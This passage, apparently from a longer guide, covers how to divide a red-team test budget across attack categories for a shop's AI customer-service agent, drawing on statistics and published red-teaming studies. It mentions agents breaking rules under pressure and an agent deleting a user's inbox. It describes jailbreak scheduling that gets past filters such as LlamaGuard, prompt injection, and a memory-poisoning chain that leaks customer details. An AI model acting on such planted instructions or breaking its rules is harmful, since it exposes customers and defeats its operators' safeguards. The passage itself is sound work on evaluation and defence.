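| 60 goals in each of five categories | About 5% | 70% |
| 150 goals in each of two categories | About 2% | 95% |

The second plan works better in its two categories but gives no bound for the other three. It is also less likely to find a weakness when the shop doesn't know which category it is in. If a single 2% weakness is equally likely to be in any of the five categories, the broad plan has a 70% chance of finding it, and the second plan has a 38% chance (two-fifths of 95%).

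*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to public test sets for harmful text. A clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviews, gives 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a clean result on a set of 520. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

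These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the shop's 60 goals were really ten ideas, each reworded six times, zero successes would leave an upper bound closer to 26% than to 5%. Published zeros also often come from tests that aren't independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' own documents. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's denominator counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, so neither number can be used directly as $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without a denominator or a rounding rule is even less useful, because it may not mean that nothing succeeded.

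The bound also depends on detecting the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for people who review medical trials, gives the rule of three for samples above 30, but advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. In a scan, detection depends on the judge, and a judge that reads only the agent's replies could miss several refunds.

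Some scanners are built only to find weaknesses. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes one that sends at most one light probe when the agent lacks the relevant capability, and otherwise starts with mild attacks and escalates only after a refusal. The scanner stops testing for a type of weakness as soon as it confirms one instance. This is an efficient way to list what needs fixing, but it leaves very little data for estimating how often attacks succeed.

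### Estimating a success rate

For the second aim, the shop wants the weighted success rate $\sum_c w_c p_c$, where $w_c$ is the weight it set for category $c$ from expected attacks and harm. Dividing a sample among groups to estimate an average like this is an old problem in survey statistics. The standard solution, Neyman allocation, dates from 1934:

$$n_c \propto w_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result. It is largest when half the attacks succeed and shrinks towards zero as nearly all of them fail, because results that are almost always the same take few tests to pin down. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that the shop could reach the same division one test at a time. A category with $n_c$ tests so far contributes $w_c^2 p_c(1-p_c)/n_c$ to the variance of the estimate. One more test reduces that contribution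 by

$$\frac{w_c^2\,p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c(n_c+1)}$$

and always testing the category with the largest reduction gives the best possible division for any budget.

The shop doesn't know its success rates yet, so it assumes them. For tool misuse, it assumes 10%, which gives $0.40 \times \sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} = 0.12$. The five products add up to about 0.309, so tool misuse gets $0.12/0.309$ of the 300 goals, or 117. The last column shows how many goals each category would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

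| Category | Weight | Assumed success rate | Goals for estimating the weighted rate | Goals for a 95% chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 0.40 | 10% | 117 | 29 |
| Goal manipulation | 0.25 | 20% | 97 | 14 |
| Privilege abuse | 0.20 | 10% | 58 | 29 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.10 | 5% | 21 | 59 |
| Harmful content | 0.05 | 2% | 7 | 149 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 300 | 280 |

Tests meant to estimate the average go mostly to the categories that affect it most, while finding failures takes the most tests where they are rarest. Following the last column exactly would put half the scan's tests into harmful content, the category with the lowest weight, so the shop would probably accept a lower chance of finding a failure there.

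With the assumed rates, the weighted success rate is 11.6%. The shop estimates that attacks put $20,000 at stake each year, so it would lose about $2,300 a year. Testing the 300 goals would estimate this loss to within about $700 either way, provided that the goals resemble real attacks.

Neyman allocation improves on an equal split mostly because it accounts for the weights. Sixty goals per category would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 under Neyman allocation. Dividing the goals by weight alone (120, 75, 60, 30 and 15) also gives 1.8, to one decimal place. A shop that doesn't know its success rates could therefore leave out the square root and lose almost no precision. The square root would matter more if the rates varied widely, for example from 0.1% to 50%.

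### Why each category needs a minimum

Seven goals are enough to estimate harmful content's small contribution to the average, but too few to support any conclusion about harmful content itself. They have only a 13% chance of exposing the assumed 2% weakness. If all seven attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. That figure comes from solving $(1-p)^7 = 0.05$ exactly, because the rule of three, which gives 43%, is too rough for a sample this small. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, recommends a formula for zero events partly because it lets researchers choose their confidence level. At 90% confidence, the shop's bound would be 28%, which is hardly more reassuring.

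A minimum of 30 goals per category would raise the standard error only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.86 points, and would lower the upper bound after a clean result on harmful content from 35% to just under 10%. Memory poisoning and harmful content would get 30 goals each, and the formula would divide the other 240 into 103 for tool misuse, 86 for goal manipulation and 51 for privilege abuse.

Tests can also differ in cost. A memory poisoning test needs at least two sessions, one to plant the false note and one to see whether it changes the agent's behaviour. Morikawa and colleagues show that the best allocation divides each category's share by the square root of its cost per test. If memory poisoning tests cost four times as much as the others, their share would roughly halve, which is another reason to set a minimum.

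### Where the assumed rates come from

The formula depends on how much results vary within each category, which can't be known before testing. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates this variation by running a stand-in model ten times on each input and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) compared allocation by predicted variation with allocation by group size and found that using the predictions could help or harm.

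Another option is to use part of the budget for a pilot. *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes asking every question a few times, measuring how much the answers vary, and using the Neyman formula to divide the remaining budget.

A small pilot can be badly misleading for attacks that rarely succeed. If memory poisoning succeeds 5% of the time, ten pilot goals have a 60% chance of producing no success. The measured spread is then zero, so the formula gives memory poisoning no more tests and the estimate is never corrected. In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that relied on a small pilot in this way could have errors more than ten times as large as those of more careful methods. The researchers' own method treats each group's spread as uncertain and draws a plausible value for it before choosing which group to test next, so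 a group with little data still gets tested now and then. On a set of online comments, its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with an equal split.

If the shop only wants to make a decision, such as whether to move the agent to a new model, Neyman allocation may not be the fastest method, even though it gives the most precise estimate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) analyses tests that stop once the evidence is strong enough and finds that Neyman allocation can undersample the prompts that delay the decision.

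### Testing in proportion to expected use

Software engineers had a different answer to this problem long before language models. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, proposed allocating effort according to how people will use a system. An operational profile lists everything the system does and how often. Musa's StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, gives the example of a call-forwarding service with 500 test cases. Fax calls make up 17% of its use, so they get 85 of the tests.

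*An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering* (Musa and Williams, 2014) illustrates the benefit of dividing effort by use with a program that has two functions. One accounts for 90% of use and the other for 10%, each has ten faults, and fixing a fault takes an hour. Splitting ten hours equally leaves five faults in each function. Spending nine hours on the popular function and one on the other leaves one fault in the popular function and nine in the other. Both splits leave ten faults, but weighting the faults by use gives $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$ for the second split, compared with 5 for the equal split.

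The slides also adjust the method for cases where how often an operation is used is a poor guide to how many tests it needs. Recovering from a hardware failure accounts for one operation in a million, so it initially gets none of the 500 tests. Every operation then gets at least one. Recovery is also critical, and the designers want it to fail 4,000 times less often than the whole system, so they multiply its share by 4,000, which gives it two tests.

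A pure profile of the shop's expected attacks would assign 200 goals to tool misuse, 25 to goal manipulation, 20 to privilege abuse, 5 to memory poisoning and 50 to harmful content. Harmful content would get ten times as many tests as memory poisoning. The shop's weights correct this by multiplying by harm, much as Musa adjusts for critical operations.

A profile fits accidents much better than attacks because attackers, unlike telephone subscribers, adapt. If the shop wants to know how often its agent refunds the wrong order on an ordinary day, it should test ordinary tickets in the proportions customers send them.

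### Letting early results steer the scan

A fixed plan can't respond to what the scan discovers. Adaptive methods treat each option as a slot machine with an unknown payout and decide after every result which one to play next. This is known as a multi-armed bandit problem. The difficulty is balancing options that have worked so far against options that have had few chances. Thompson sampling, from 1933, strikes the balance with random draws. The shop could use it on its categories like this:

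1. Give each category a distribution over possible success rates. With no prior information, every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.
2. Draw one rate at random from each category's distribution.
3. Run an attack goal from the category with the highest draw.
4. Update that category's distribution with the result. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures it is $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+f)$, which has its mean at $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$ and narrows as results accumulate.
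5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose that after ten goals in each category, three goal manipulation attacks have worked and no harmful content attack has. The distributions for their success rates have means of 33% and 8%. Harmful content still gets the higher draw about once in 22 times, because ten failures don't rule out a fairly high success rate. As more harmful content attacks fail, the scan tests that category less often.

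In this form, the method favors the categories where attacks succeed most often, even if those attacks do little harm. To correct for this, the shop could multiply each draw by the category's average harm before comparing them. Morikawa and colleagues use the same kind of random draw but draw spreads instead of success rates, so their scan tests the categories whose estimates are most uncertain.

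### When an old ranking stops working

The most direct test of these ideas in red-teaming is *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), published in October. Its researchers took a fixed library of 30 attacks and asked which to try first when each harmful request allows only five attempts. They compared four policies on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2:

- A fixed ranking orders the attacks by their success rates on 50 earlier requests.
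- In guided ranking, GPT-4o reorders the attacks for each request, using the old success rates and a description of how each attack works.
- Thompson sampling starts from the old rates, which count for as much as five tests, and updates them as results come in.
- The combined policy adjusts GPT-4o's ranking with a running tally of successes and failures.

Without extra defences, the choice of policy made little difference within five attempts. The researchers then put three defences in front of GPT-5.2. Backtranslation tries to infer the underlying intent of a request, SmoothLLM makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt and checks whether the answers agree, and LlamaGuard is a model that detects harmful text. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one of the first five attacks worked.

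| Policy | No defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking | 77.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Guided ranking | 79.0% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 34.6% |

Under LlamaGuard, the fixed ranking's success rate fell from 77% to 19%. The top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. The outdated ranking explains only part of the fall, since the best policy recovered about 16 of the 58 lost points. Much of the rest is presumably due to LlamaGuard blocking attacks as intended.

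A scan that reused last year's five best attacks would have made the defended model look nearly twice as safe as it was against five attacks chosen from a better ranking.

Thompson sampling sometimes did worse than the fixed ranking. Against DeepSeek, it succeeded on the first attempt 86.2% of the time, compared with 92% for the fixed ranking, because it used some attempts on attacks that the old data had already shown to be weaker. Against Gemma, it succeeded within five attempts 87% of the time, compared with 90%. Its success rate within five attempts also varied by 2 to 8 points depending on the order of the requests. Thompson sampling helped most when there was no old data. Against undefended GPT-5.2, it succeeded within five attempts for 64% of requests without any old data, compared with 19% for trying attacks in random order.

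### What planners leave out

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) compared planners for a contest that Amazon ran on AI coding assistants. Each planner started from 200 conversations divided equally among seven types of attack, then chose the attack for each of another 200. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the planner kept dividing conversations equally, 70.5% with Thompson sampling, and 65.5% with UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the score of any option it has seldom tried.

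Against the much weaker LLaMA 3.1 8B, the paper reports success rates of 78% for equal turns and 84% to 85% for the planners. But its counts for the seven attack types under equal turns add up to 164 successes, or 82%, instead of the stated 156. If 164 is correct, the planners gained only two or three percentage points.

They also left gaps in coverage. Thompson sampling made 121 of its 200 attempts with one attack type and none with two of the others. One of those two, a style based on role-play, had worked in 25 of 28 conversations when each type got equal turns. Skipping it doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks if another type works just as often, but it leaves a weakness off the list a developer may need. Horal and colleagues chose UCB for the contest partly because it kept trying all seven types.

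Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, measured this trade-off on a larger scale. Their system combines about 50,000 harmful requests with 13,000 attack tactics. A small neural network, using a form of Thompson sampling, picks the combinations that another model turns into attacks. They ran it with an exploratory setting and an aggressive one, and compared both with random combinations. These are the results of 10,000 trials of each against Llama-3-70B:

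| Way of choosing | Successful attacks | Different requests among the successes | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Exploratory | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The aggressive setting had a much higher success rate, with almost three times as many successes as the exploratory one, but it covered fewer requests, using each about four times on average. The exploratory setting is better for a team that wants to know what the model will help with. It also beat random choice on both successes and requests covered, without making the attacks noticeably more alike.

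Exploration reduces success most when attempts are few. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) used UCB to choose among ten attack styles. Against GPT-4o, their method succeeded on the first attempt for 29.8% of requests, compared with 48.2% for an earlier method, Atoxia. Within ten attempts, it succeeded for 93.3%, compared with 82.4% for Atoxia. They counted any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, so all four figures may be too high.

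### From attacks on chatbots to categories for agents

These experiments tested how to choose attacks on language models that produce text, not how to choose categories for testing an agent that calls tools. In the closest experiment, a second one by Horal and colleagues, planners chose among ten topics of harmful code, such as ransomware and adware. Thompson sampling used 27% of its conversations on ransomware and 3% on adware. Its success rate was 86.5%, compared with 84% for equal turns and 87.5% for the best planner. If each planner had about 200 conversations, as in the main comparison, these differences could easily be due to chance.

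*AutoPI* (2026) attacks tool-using agents in the AgentDojo environment, but it chooses among techniques rather than categories. One version tries each of 132 techniques once per scenario, then reworks some of the failures. Another keeps refining its opening attack. The first version covered the most techniques of any attacker tested, but the second had a higher success rate, so the trade-off between coverage and success seems to apply to agents too.

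It is less certain to carry over to categories. A technique that works on a model once will often work again, so an early success is a good reason to reuse it. But a category such as privilege abuse contains many unrelated goals, and success on one may be little evidence of success on another. The shop also has 300 goals rather than 10,000 trials, which gives a planner few results to learn from.

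### Correcting the rates afterwards

The shop can't take the success rates from an adaptive scan at face value. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that when a method favours options that have done well, the average result for each option tends to fall below its true rate. An option that starts with bad luck gets few further tests, so its average stays low, while one that starts with good luck gets more tests, which bring its average back down.

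For example, suppose the true success rate for goal manipulation is 20%. A simple planner tries five goals, drops the category if none works, and otherwise runs 45 more. It has a 33% chance of dropping the category and reporting 0%. Over many scans, the average reported rate would be 14%. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) reports that this bias also distorts ordinary confidence intervals, so the 3/n bound isn't safe here either.

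The scan's overall success rate, by contrast, is too high, because the planner spends most of its attempts on whatever works. Horal and colleagues report rates of both 29% and 70.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same seven attack types. Stopping at the first success, as the scanner in *Securing the AI Agent* does, also inflates a rate. If each attack has a 10% chance of working and the scanner divides one success by the number of attempts it took, the calculated rate averages 26%.

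Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to results that the planner was unlikely to collect. That requires a log of the planner's probabilities at every step, and it works poorly for a category that the planner almost never picked. The shop could more simply choose 200 of its goals in advance, with a minimum for each category, and calculate success rates only from those. A planner can then use the other 100 to look for failures, which the report lists as things to fix, without a percentage.

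## What a narrower scan can miss

Formulas and planners can only divide tests among the categories in the scan. A team with little time may test only the one or two categories that worry it most. It then learns more about those categories but nothing about the rest, and reweighting the results afterwards can't make up for the missing tests.

### The range that untested categories leave

The shop's overall risk $R$ is the weighted success rate from the last section, with $r_c$ for the success rate in category $c$:

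$$R = \sum_c w_c r_c$$

Suppose the shop tests only tool misuse and goal manipulation, and finds success rates of 10% and 20%. (These rates are invented, like all the shop's figures.) With weights of 0.40 and 0.25, the two categories add 0.04 and 0.05 to $R$. Privilege abuse, memory poisoning and harmful content have a combined weight of 0.35, and their success rates could be anything from 0% to 100%. All the shop knows is that

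$$0.09 \le R \le 0.09 + 0.35 = 0.44$$

Attacks put $20,000 at stake each year, so the expected loss is between 9% and 44% of that, or $1,800 to $8,800. Running another 10,000 tests on the same two categories would make the 9% more precise but wouldn't narrow the 35-point gap.

The shop could rescale the two tested weights so that they add up to 1, which gives $0.09/0.65$, or 13.8%. But that assumes attacks in the untested categories succeed as often, on average, as those in the tested ones. If the untested rates were really 10%, 5% and 2%, the true figure would be 11.6%. If privilege abuse succeeded 60% of the time instead of 10%, the true figure would be 21.6%. The estimate would be 13.8% in both cases because the scan doesn't test those categories.

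Success rates of 100% in all three categories are unlikely, and the shop may have good reasons to think so, but those reasons have to come from outside the scan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the same point about test sets in general. A clean result limits the rate of harm on inputs like the ones tested. It doesn't limit the rate in actual use unless something links the tested inputs to those the agent receives in use, because all the harm could come from inputs that the tests rarely include.

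### One agent, three headline rates

Assume that the agent's true success rates are 10% for tool misuse, 20% for goal manipulation, 10% for privilege abuse, 5% for memory poisoning and 2% for harmful content. Three scans of 300 goals would then report, on average:

| Scan | Expected successes | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five categories, 60 goals each | 28.2 | 9.4% |
| Tool misuse and goal manipulation, 150 goals each | 45 | 15.0% |
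| Memory poisoning and harmful content, 150 goals each | 10.5 | 3.5% |

The agent is the same each time and every verdict is correct. A vendor who wanted a low number could test only memory poisoning and harmful content.

Changing the mix of goals can also hide progress. Suppose the shop cuts the attack success rate in all five categories by a quarter, but also narrows its scan to tool misuse and goal manipulation. The headline rate rises from 9.4% to 11.25%, so a manager comparing the two reports would think the fixes had made the agent worse.

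Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much as a poll estimates a vote. The quantity it estimates depends on what counts as success, the conditions of the attack (such as the number of tries), and the goal distribution, which is how often each kind of goal comes up. A scan with a different goal distribution therefore estimates a different quantity.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Their example of incoherence is a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Running more tests wouldn't make the 9.4% and the 15% comparable, just as adding patients wouldn't fix that trial.

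A scan's results can be invalid because its goals don't belong in their category. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that some were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, they found only one clear violation. The judge can also distort a comparison. In their worked example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

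A narrow scan can still be useful. The shop can compare two runs of the same scan if the goals, number of tries and judge stay the same. It can also treat a successful attack as what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. If the agent pays $180 for a working coffee machine, it has a weakness, whatever mix of goals the scan used. And if two different scans both report results by category, a reader can compare their tool misuse results instead of their headline figures.

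### Can one category stand in for another?

Narrowing would matter less if an agent that resisted one kind of attack tended to resist the others. Li and colleagues tested this by running twelve models on four of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks in their survey. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant instructions in what the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts it under pressure to break a rule to meet a target. Here are five of the models, with higher numbers meaning less safe:

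| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The agreement score of 0.10 mentioned earlier is Kendall's W for these four rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its p-value was 0.94, and Li and colleagues concluded that the rankings agree no better than random ones would.

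The comparison is too small to show that the categories are unrelated. W covers only the 11 models with complete results, and ten of those tied at 0% on InjecAgent, so their InjecAgent scores barely rank them. AgentDojo and InjecAgent also test the same category. With four rankings of 11 models, W had to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement.

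The AgentDojo column is also hard to believe. Three of the strongest models follow every planted instruction on AgentDojo but none on InjecAgent. Grok, the worst of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, is the safest on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's most effective attack had worked only 11% of the time against a much older Claude model.

Li and colleagues suggest that very capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones, and note that the pattern holds across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. A reversed score would produce the same pattern. They calculate the attack success rate as one minus a "security" score, so if that score already counted successful attacks, the whole column is reversed. Flipping it back and recalculating W from the published, rounded scores gives about 0.56, which would be significant agreement. The same calculation on the column as published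 gives about 0.19 rather than the reported 0.10, perhaps because it treats ties differently. Until someone checks the scoring, the 0.10 is weak evidence.

Some of the differences don't depend on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same scores on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, but Gemini broke rules in 45% of the ODCV-Bench runs and Claude in 12%, a gap too wide to be due to chance. GPT-5.1 resisted AgentLAB's blunt injections far better than the benchmark's attempts to cause gradual drift. Baek and colleagues describe a similar contrast between multi-agent systems. Chains of agents that pass messages along were especially vulnerable in a study of tampered messages, but were among the arrangements that leaked less in a study of private data.

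The shop therefore can't safely infer a good score on privilege abuse from a good score on tool misuse. Success rates may well be related across categories, but these exceptions are too large to ignore.

### What a tick on a coverage list is worth

A list of categories can look complete when the tests behind it are narrow. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 40 benchmarks have each risk as a main focus and looked at how those benchmarks work. Memory is a main focus of seven, more than most risks. Six of the seven deal only with memory and stored data, and all six test agents against an attacker who plants something harmful. None tests what happens when an agent drops a safety instruction while shortening its own context to save space. Li and colleagues cite a real case in which an agent that had been told to confirm before acting started deleting its user's inbox.

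The same could happen at the shop. After a long exchange with a customer, the agent's program might summarise the conversation and leave out the length of the returns period. A scan that lists "memory" as covered would probably not test for this.

Nine benchmarks cover multi-agent risk, but they all run in isolated test environments with a limited set of tools. Almost all the benchmarks for environmental risk involve robots in simulated homes. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, which includes behaving consistently when a request is reworded, but no benchmark is devoted to it.

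King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use more careful language in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, including the requests each agent's tools made to the operating system, to see whether such records help detect attacks. They then compared their attacks with 25 OWASP categories: the ten in its 2025 list for language-model applications and T1 to T15 in its first list for agents.

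| Status | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | 11 | T2 Tool Misuse, T1 Memory Poisoning |
| Partial | 3 | T6 Goal Manipulation, T3 Privilege Compromise |
| Out of scope | 11 | T9 Identity Spoofing, T15 Human Manipulation |

"Represented" means that the collection includes at least one type of attack from the category. King and colleagues state that it doesn't mean they tested every variant. Goal manipulation is only partly represented because they cover only the part that leaves traces in the operating system. They give a reason for each omission. For example, they left out identity spoofing because it would need a login system, which they didn't build.

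The abstract says that the collection spans 14 of the 25 categories but doesn't mention that three of those are only partly covered. The number of examples also varies widely between attack families. The family for stealing credentials and other data has 508 successful attacks, while the family for persistent attacks and false log entries has 35. Three of the 17 attack scenarios contributed no successful attacks because the agent always refused.

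King and colleagues also trained detectors on some families of attacks and tested them on another. One detector, using both application and operating-system records, scored 0.99 on familiar families and 0.85 on new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With application records alone, the scores were 0.92 and 0.70. These results are for detectors, but a scan that only repeats familiar attacks could similarly make an agent's defences look stronger than they are.

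A scan built from published tests has the same gaps as the research. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found many benchmarks for attacks through user messages and tool responses, but few for attacks through messages between agents or through an agent's review of its own work. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies, of which 16 tested single agents and few covered attacks that last from one session to the next. The shop has only one agent, so it can ignore messages between agents, but its agent keeps notes between sessions, and those notes could carry an attack into later sessions.

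### How instructions narrow a scan

The wording of the attacker's instructions can also narrow a scan, even if no one removes a category. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were just to make the AI behave badly, while others defined every category of harm in detail.

They then took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite each one nine times, naming physical harm, psychological harm or harm to autonomy at one of three levels of detail. An attacking model used the 45 versions to produce 22,500 attacks on five language models, and 20,812 of the results were usable.

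Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The overall success rate was about 17%, so increases of that size would bring it to between 20% and 22%.

More detailed instructions didn't reliably make attacks more successful. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, and about 5% when they were more specific. But for psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best overall. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without). There were only five original sets of instructions, so other differences between them might explain both results.

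The comparison between 1.24 and 1.31 also depends on the researchers' choice of harms and models. Li and colleagues' models ranged from 4% to 74% on AgentHarm, so the choice of model would probably have mattered much more in a more varied group. The attacks also targeted models that produced text without using tools.

Feffer and colleagues' main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that coverage is largely a design decision and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms nobody was asked to look for. If the shop tells its attacking model to find ways to get an undeserved refund, it will probably get few attempts to steal addresses, even if the report lists the results under "tool misuse".

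### Narrow tests inside a category

The shop's agent has four tools (order lookup, refunds, email and notes), and attacker text can reach it through four entry points (tickets, attachments, order records and saved notes). That makes 16 combinations of tool and entry point for tool misuse alone. A scan could run 150 goals and cover only one combination if every goal seeks a refund through a PDF attachment.

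The calculation for untested categories also applies to untested attacks within a category. Suppose refund attacks through PDFs account for 60% of the expected harm from tool misuse, and 10% of them succeed. The success rate for the whole category could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the untested attacks succeed, to 46%, if all of them do. If the shop reported 10% for the whole category, it would put overall risk at 9% to 44%, when the correct range is about 7% to 58%.

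*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses a standard correction for goals that resemble each other, in which $n$ tests in groups of $m$ similar ones are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 150 refund goals are really six ideas with 25 variations each, and $\rho$ is only 0.1, they are worth about 44 independent tests. Showing the goal writer its earlier goals, as SIRAJ does, should reduce the repetition.

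A scan can also miss attacks because of the outcomes it tests for. It might test only for refunds because a ledger makes them easy to check, and leave out stolen addresses because a judge would have to read every email. The scan would then measure refunds accurately but miss a leak that could cost the shop more.

### Attacks that cross categories

Some attacks pass through memory to a later action, as Baek and colleagues describe. At the shop, a PDF might contain a claim that the delivery company has a new address for reports. The agent saves the address in its notes. A week later, another customer asks about a lost parcel, and the agent sends that customer's details to the address.

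Testing the steps separately could miss this attack. A memory test that looks for dangerous instructions in the notes would find only a contact detail, and a tool misuse test that starts each conversation with empty notes would never trigger the email. To catch it, the scan needs a test that runs through both sessions and checks where the customer's details went. A team that drops memory poisoning tests to save money therefore also loses some coverage of tool misuse.

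### Attackers who switch

The shop's estimates imply an expected loss of $2,320 a year, of which $800 comes from tool misuse and $400 from privilege abuse. Suppose a narrow scan helps the shop cut the success rate for tool misuse from 10% to 2%. If attackers don't change their behavior, the expected loss falls to $1,680 a year.

But if 20 of the 80 people who would have tried tool misuse attempt privilege abuse instead, there are 28 privilege abuse attempts a year. If 10% succeed and each success costs $500, they cost $1,400 a year. The total rises to $2,640, which is more than before the fix. Another scan of tool misuse and goal manipulation would show only the improvement.

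The example assumes that privilege abuse is as easy for newcomers as for people already attempting it, which may not be true. A customer who exaggerates a complaint may not know how to impersonate a manager. The shop can check its own records for signs that customers are switching tactics, such as a rise in claims of missing parcels after it tightens the rules on broken goods.

### What the shop gains by narrowing

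A narrow scan can measure changes that a broad one would miss. Suppose the shop fixes a weakness and the success rate for goal manipulation falls from 20% to 10%. If the shop tests 60 goals before the fix and 60 after, it has only about a one in three chance of seeing a statistically significant drop. With 150 each time, the chance is about 70%. Detecting changes in much lower rates takes far more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two models compared.

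A smaller scope also leaves time for more skilled attacks. The same paper describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If one prompt in a fixed set of prompts works per 1,000 tries on an unsafe model and per 2,000 on a safe one, about 4,400 prompts would have to fail, with no successes, to raise the odds as much. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, so a team would have to measure its own campaign's success rates on models it knows to be safe or unsafe. According to the paper, labs often build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how often their attacks break them.

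A narrow scan therefore makes sense when the shop has changed the refund tool and wants to know whether that one fix worked. It is a poor basis for deciding whether the whole agent is ready for customers.

### Keeping some tests broad

The shop can keep most of the benefit of a narrow scan and still test the other three categories. It might use 240 of its 300 goals for tool misuse and goal manipulation and 20 for each of those three. The standard error for tool misuse would rise only from 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

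If all 60 reserved attacks failed, the top of the range for overall risk would fall from 44% to about 14%. This figure uses the 95% upper bound for each of the three categories and treats the 9% from the other two as exact. At the true rates assumed above, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 60 would succeed, in which case the shop would learn that a category it had planned to skip needs proper testing. Twenty goals per category is below the minimum of 30 suggested earlier, but it is far better than skipping the category.

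Some of the reserved tests should be open-ended, with instructions to harm the shop in any way possible, because fixed categories can't reveal unlisted kinds of attack. Others should use attack types the developers haven't seen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends reporting the gap between success rates for known and unseen types, since a model may have learned to refuse only the familiar ones.

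The shop could spend less by rotating categories, testing tool misuse and goal manipulation every quarter and adding one of the other three each time. But a weakness that appears just after its category is tested could go unnoticed for nine months. Developers can also prepare for the next category if the order is fixed, so it is better to choose it at random while making sure that none waits too long.

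The shop should rescan the agent whenever it changes, rather than wait for the next scheduled scan. If the shop adds a tool that runs scripts, unexpected code execution becomes possible that day. The new tool can also make old ones more dangerous, for example by collecting data that the email tool then sends out, so the rescan should include attacks that combine them. After a new model or defence is added, the shop should try attacks from the whole library, since last year's ranking may be out of date.

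### Reporting the omissions

A report by category costs almost nothing extra because the scanner already has the results. With the reserved tests included, the shop's might look like this:

| Category | Weight | Successes / goals | What the tests left out |
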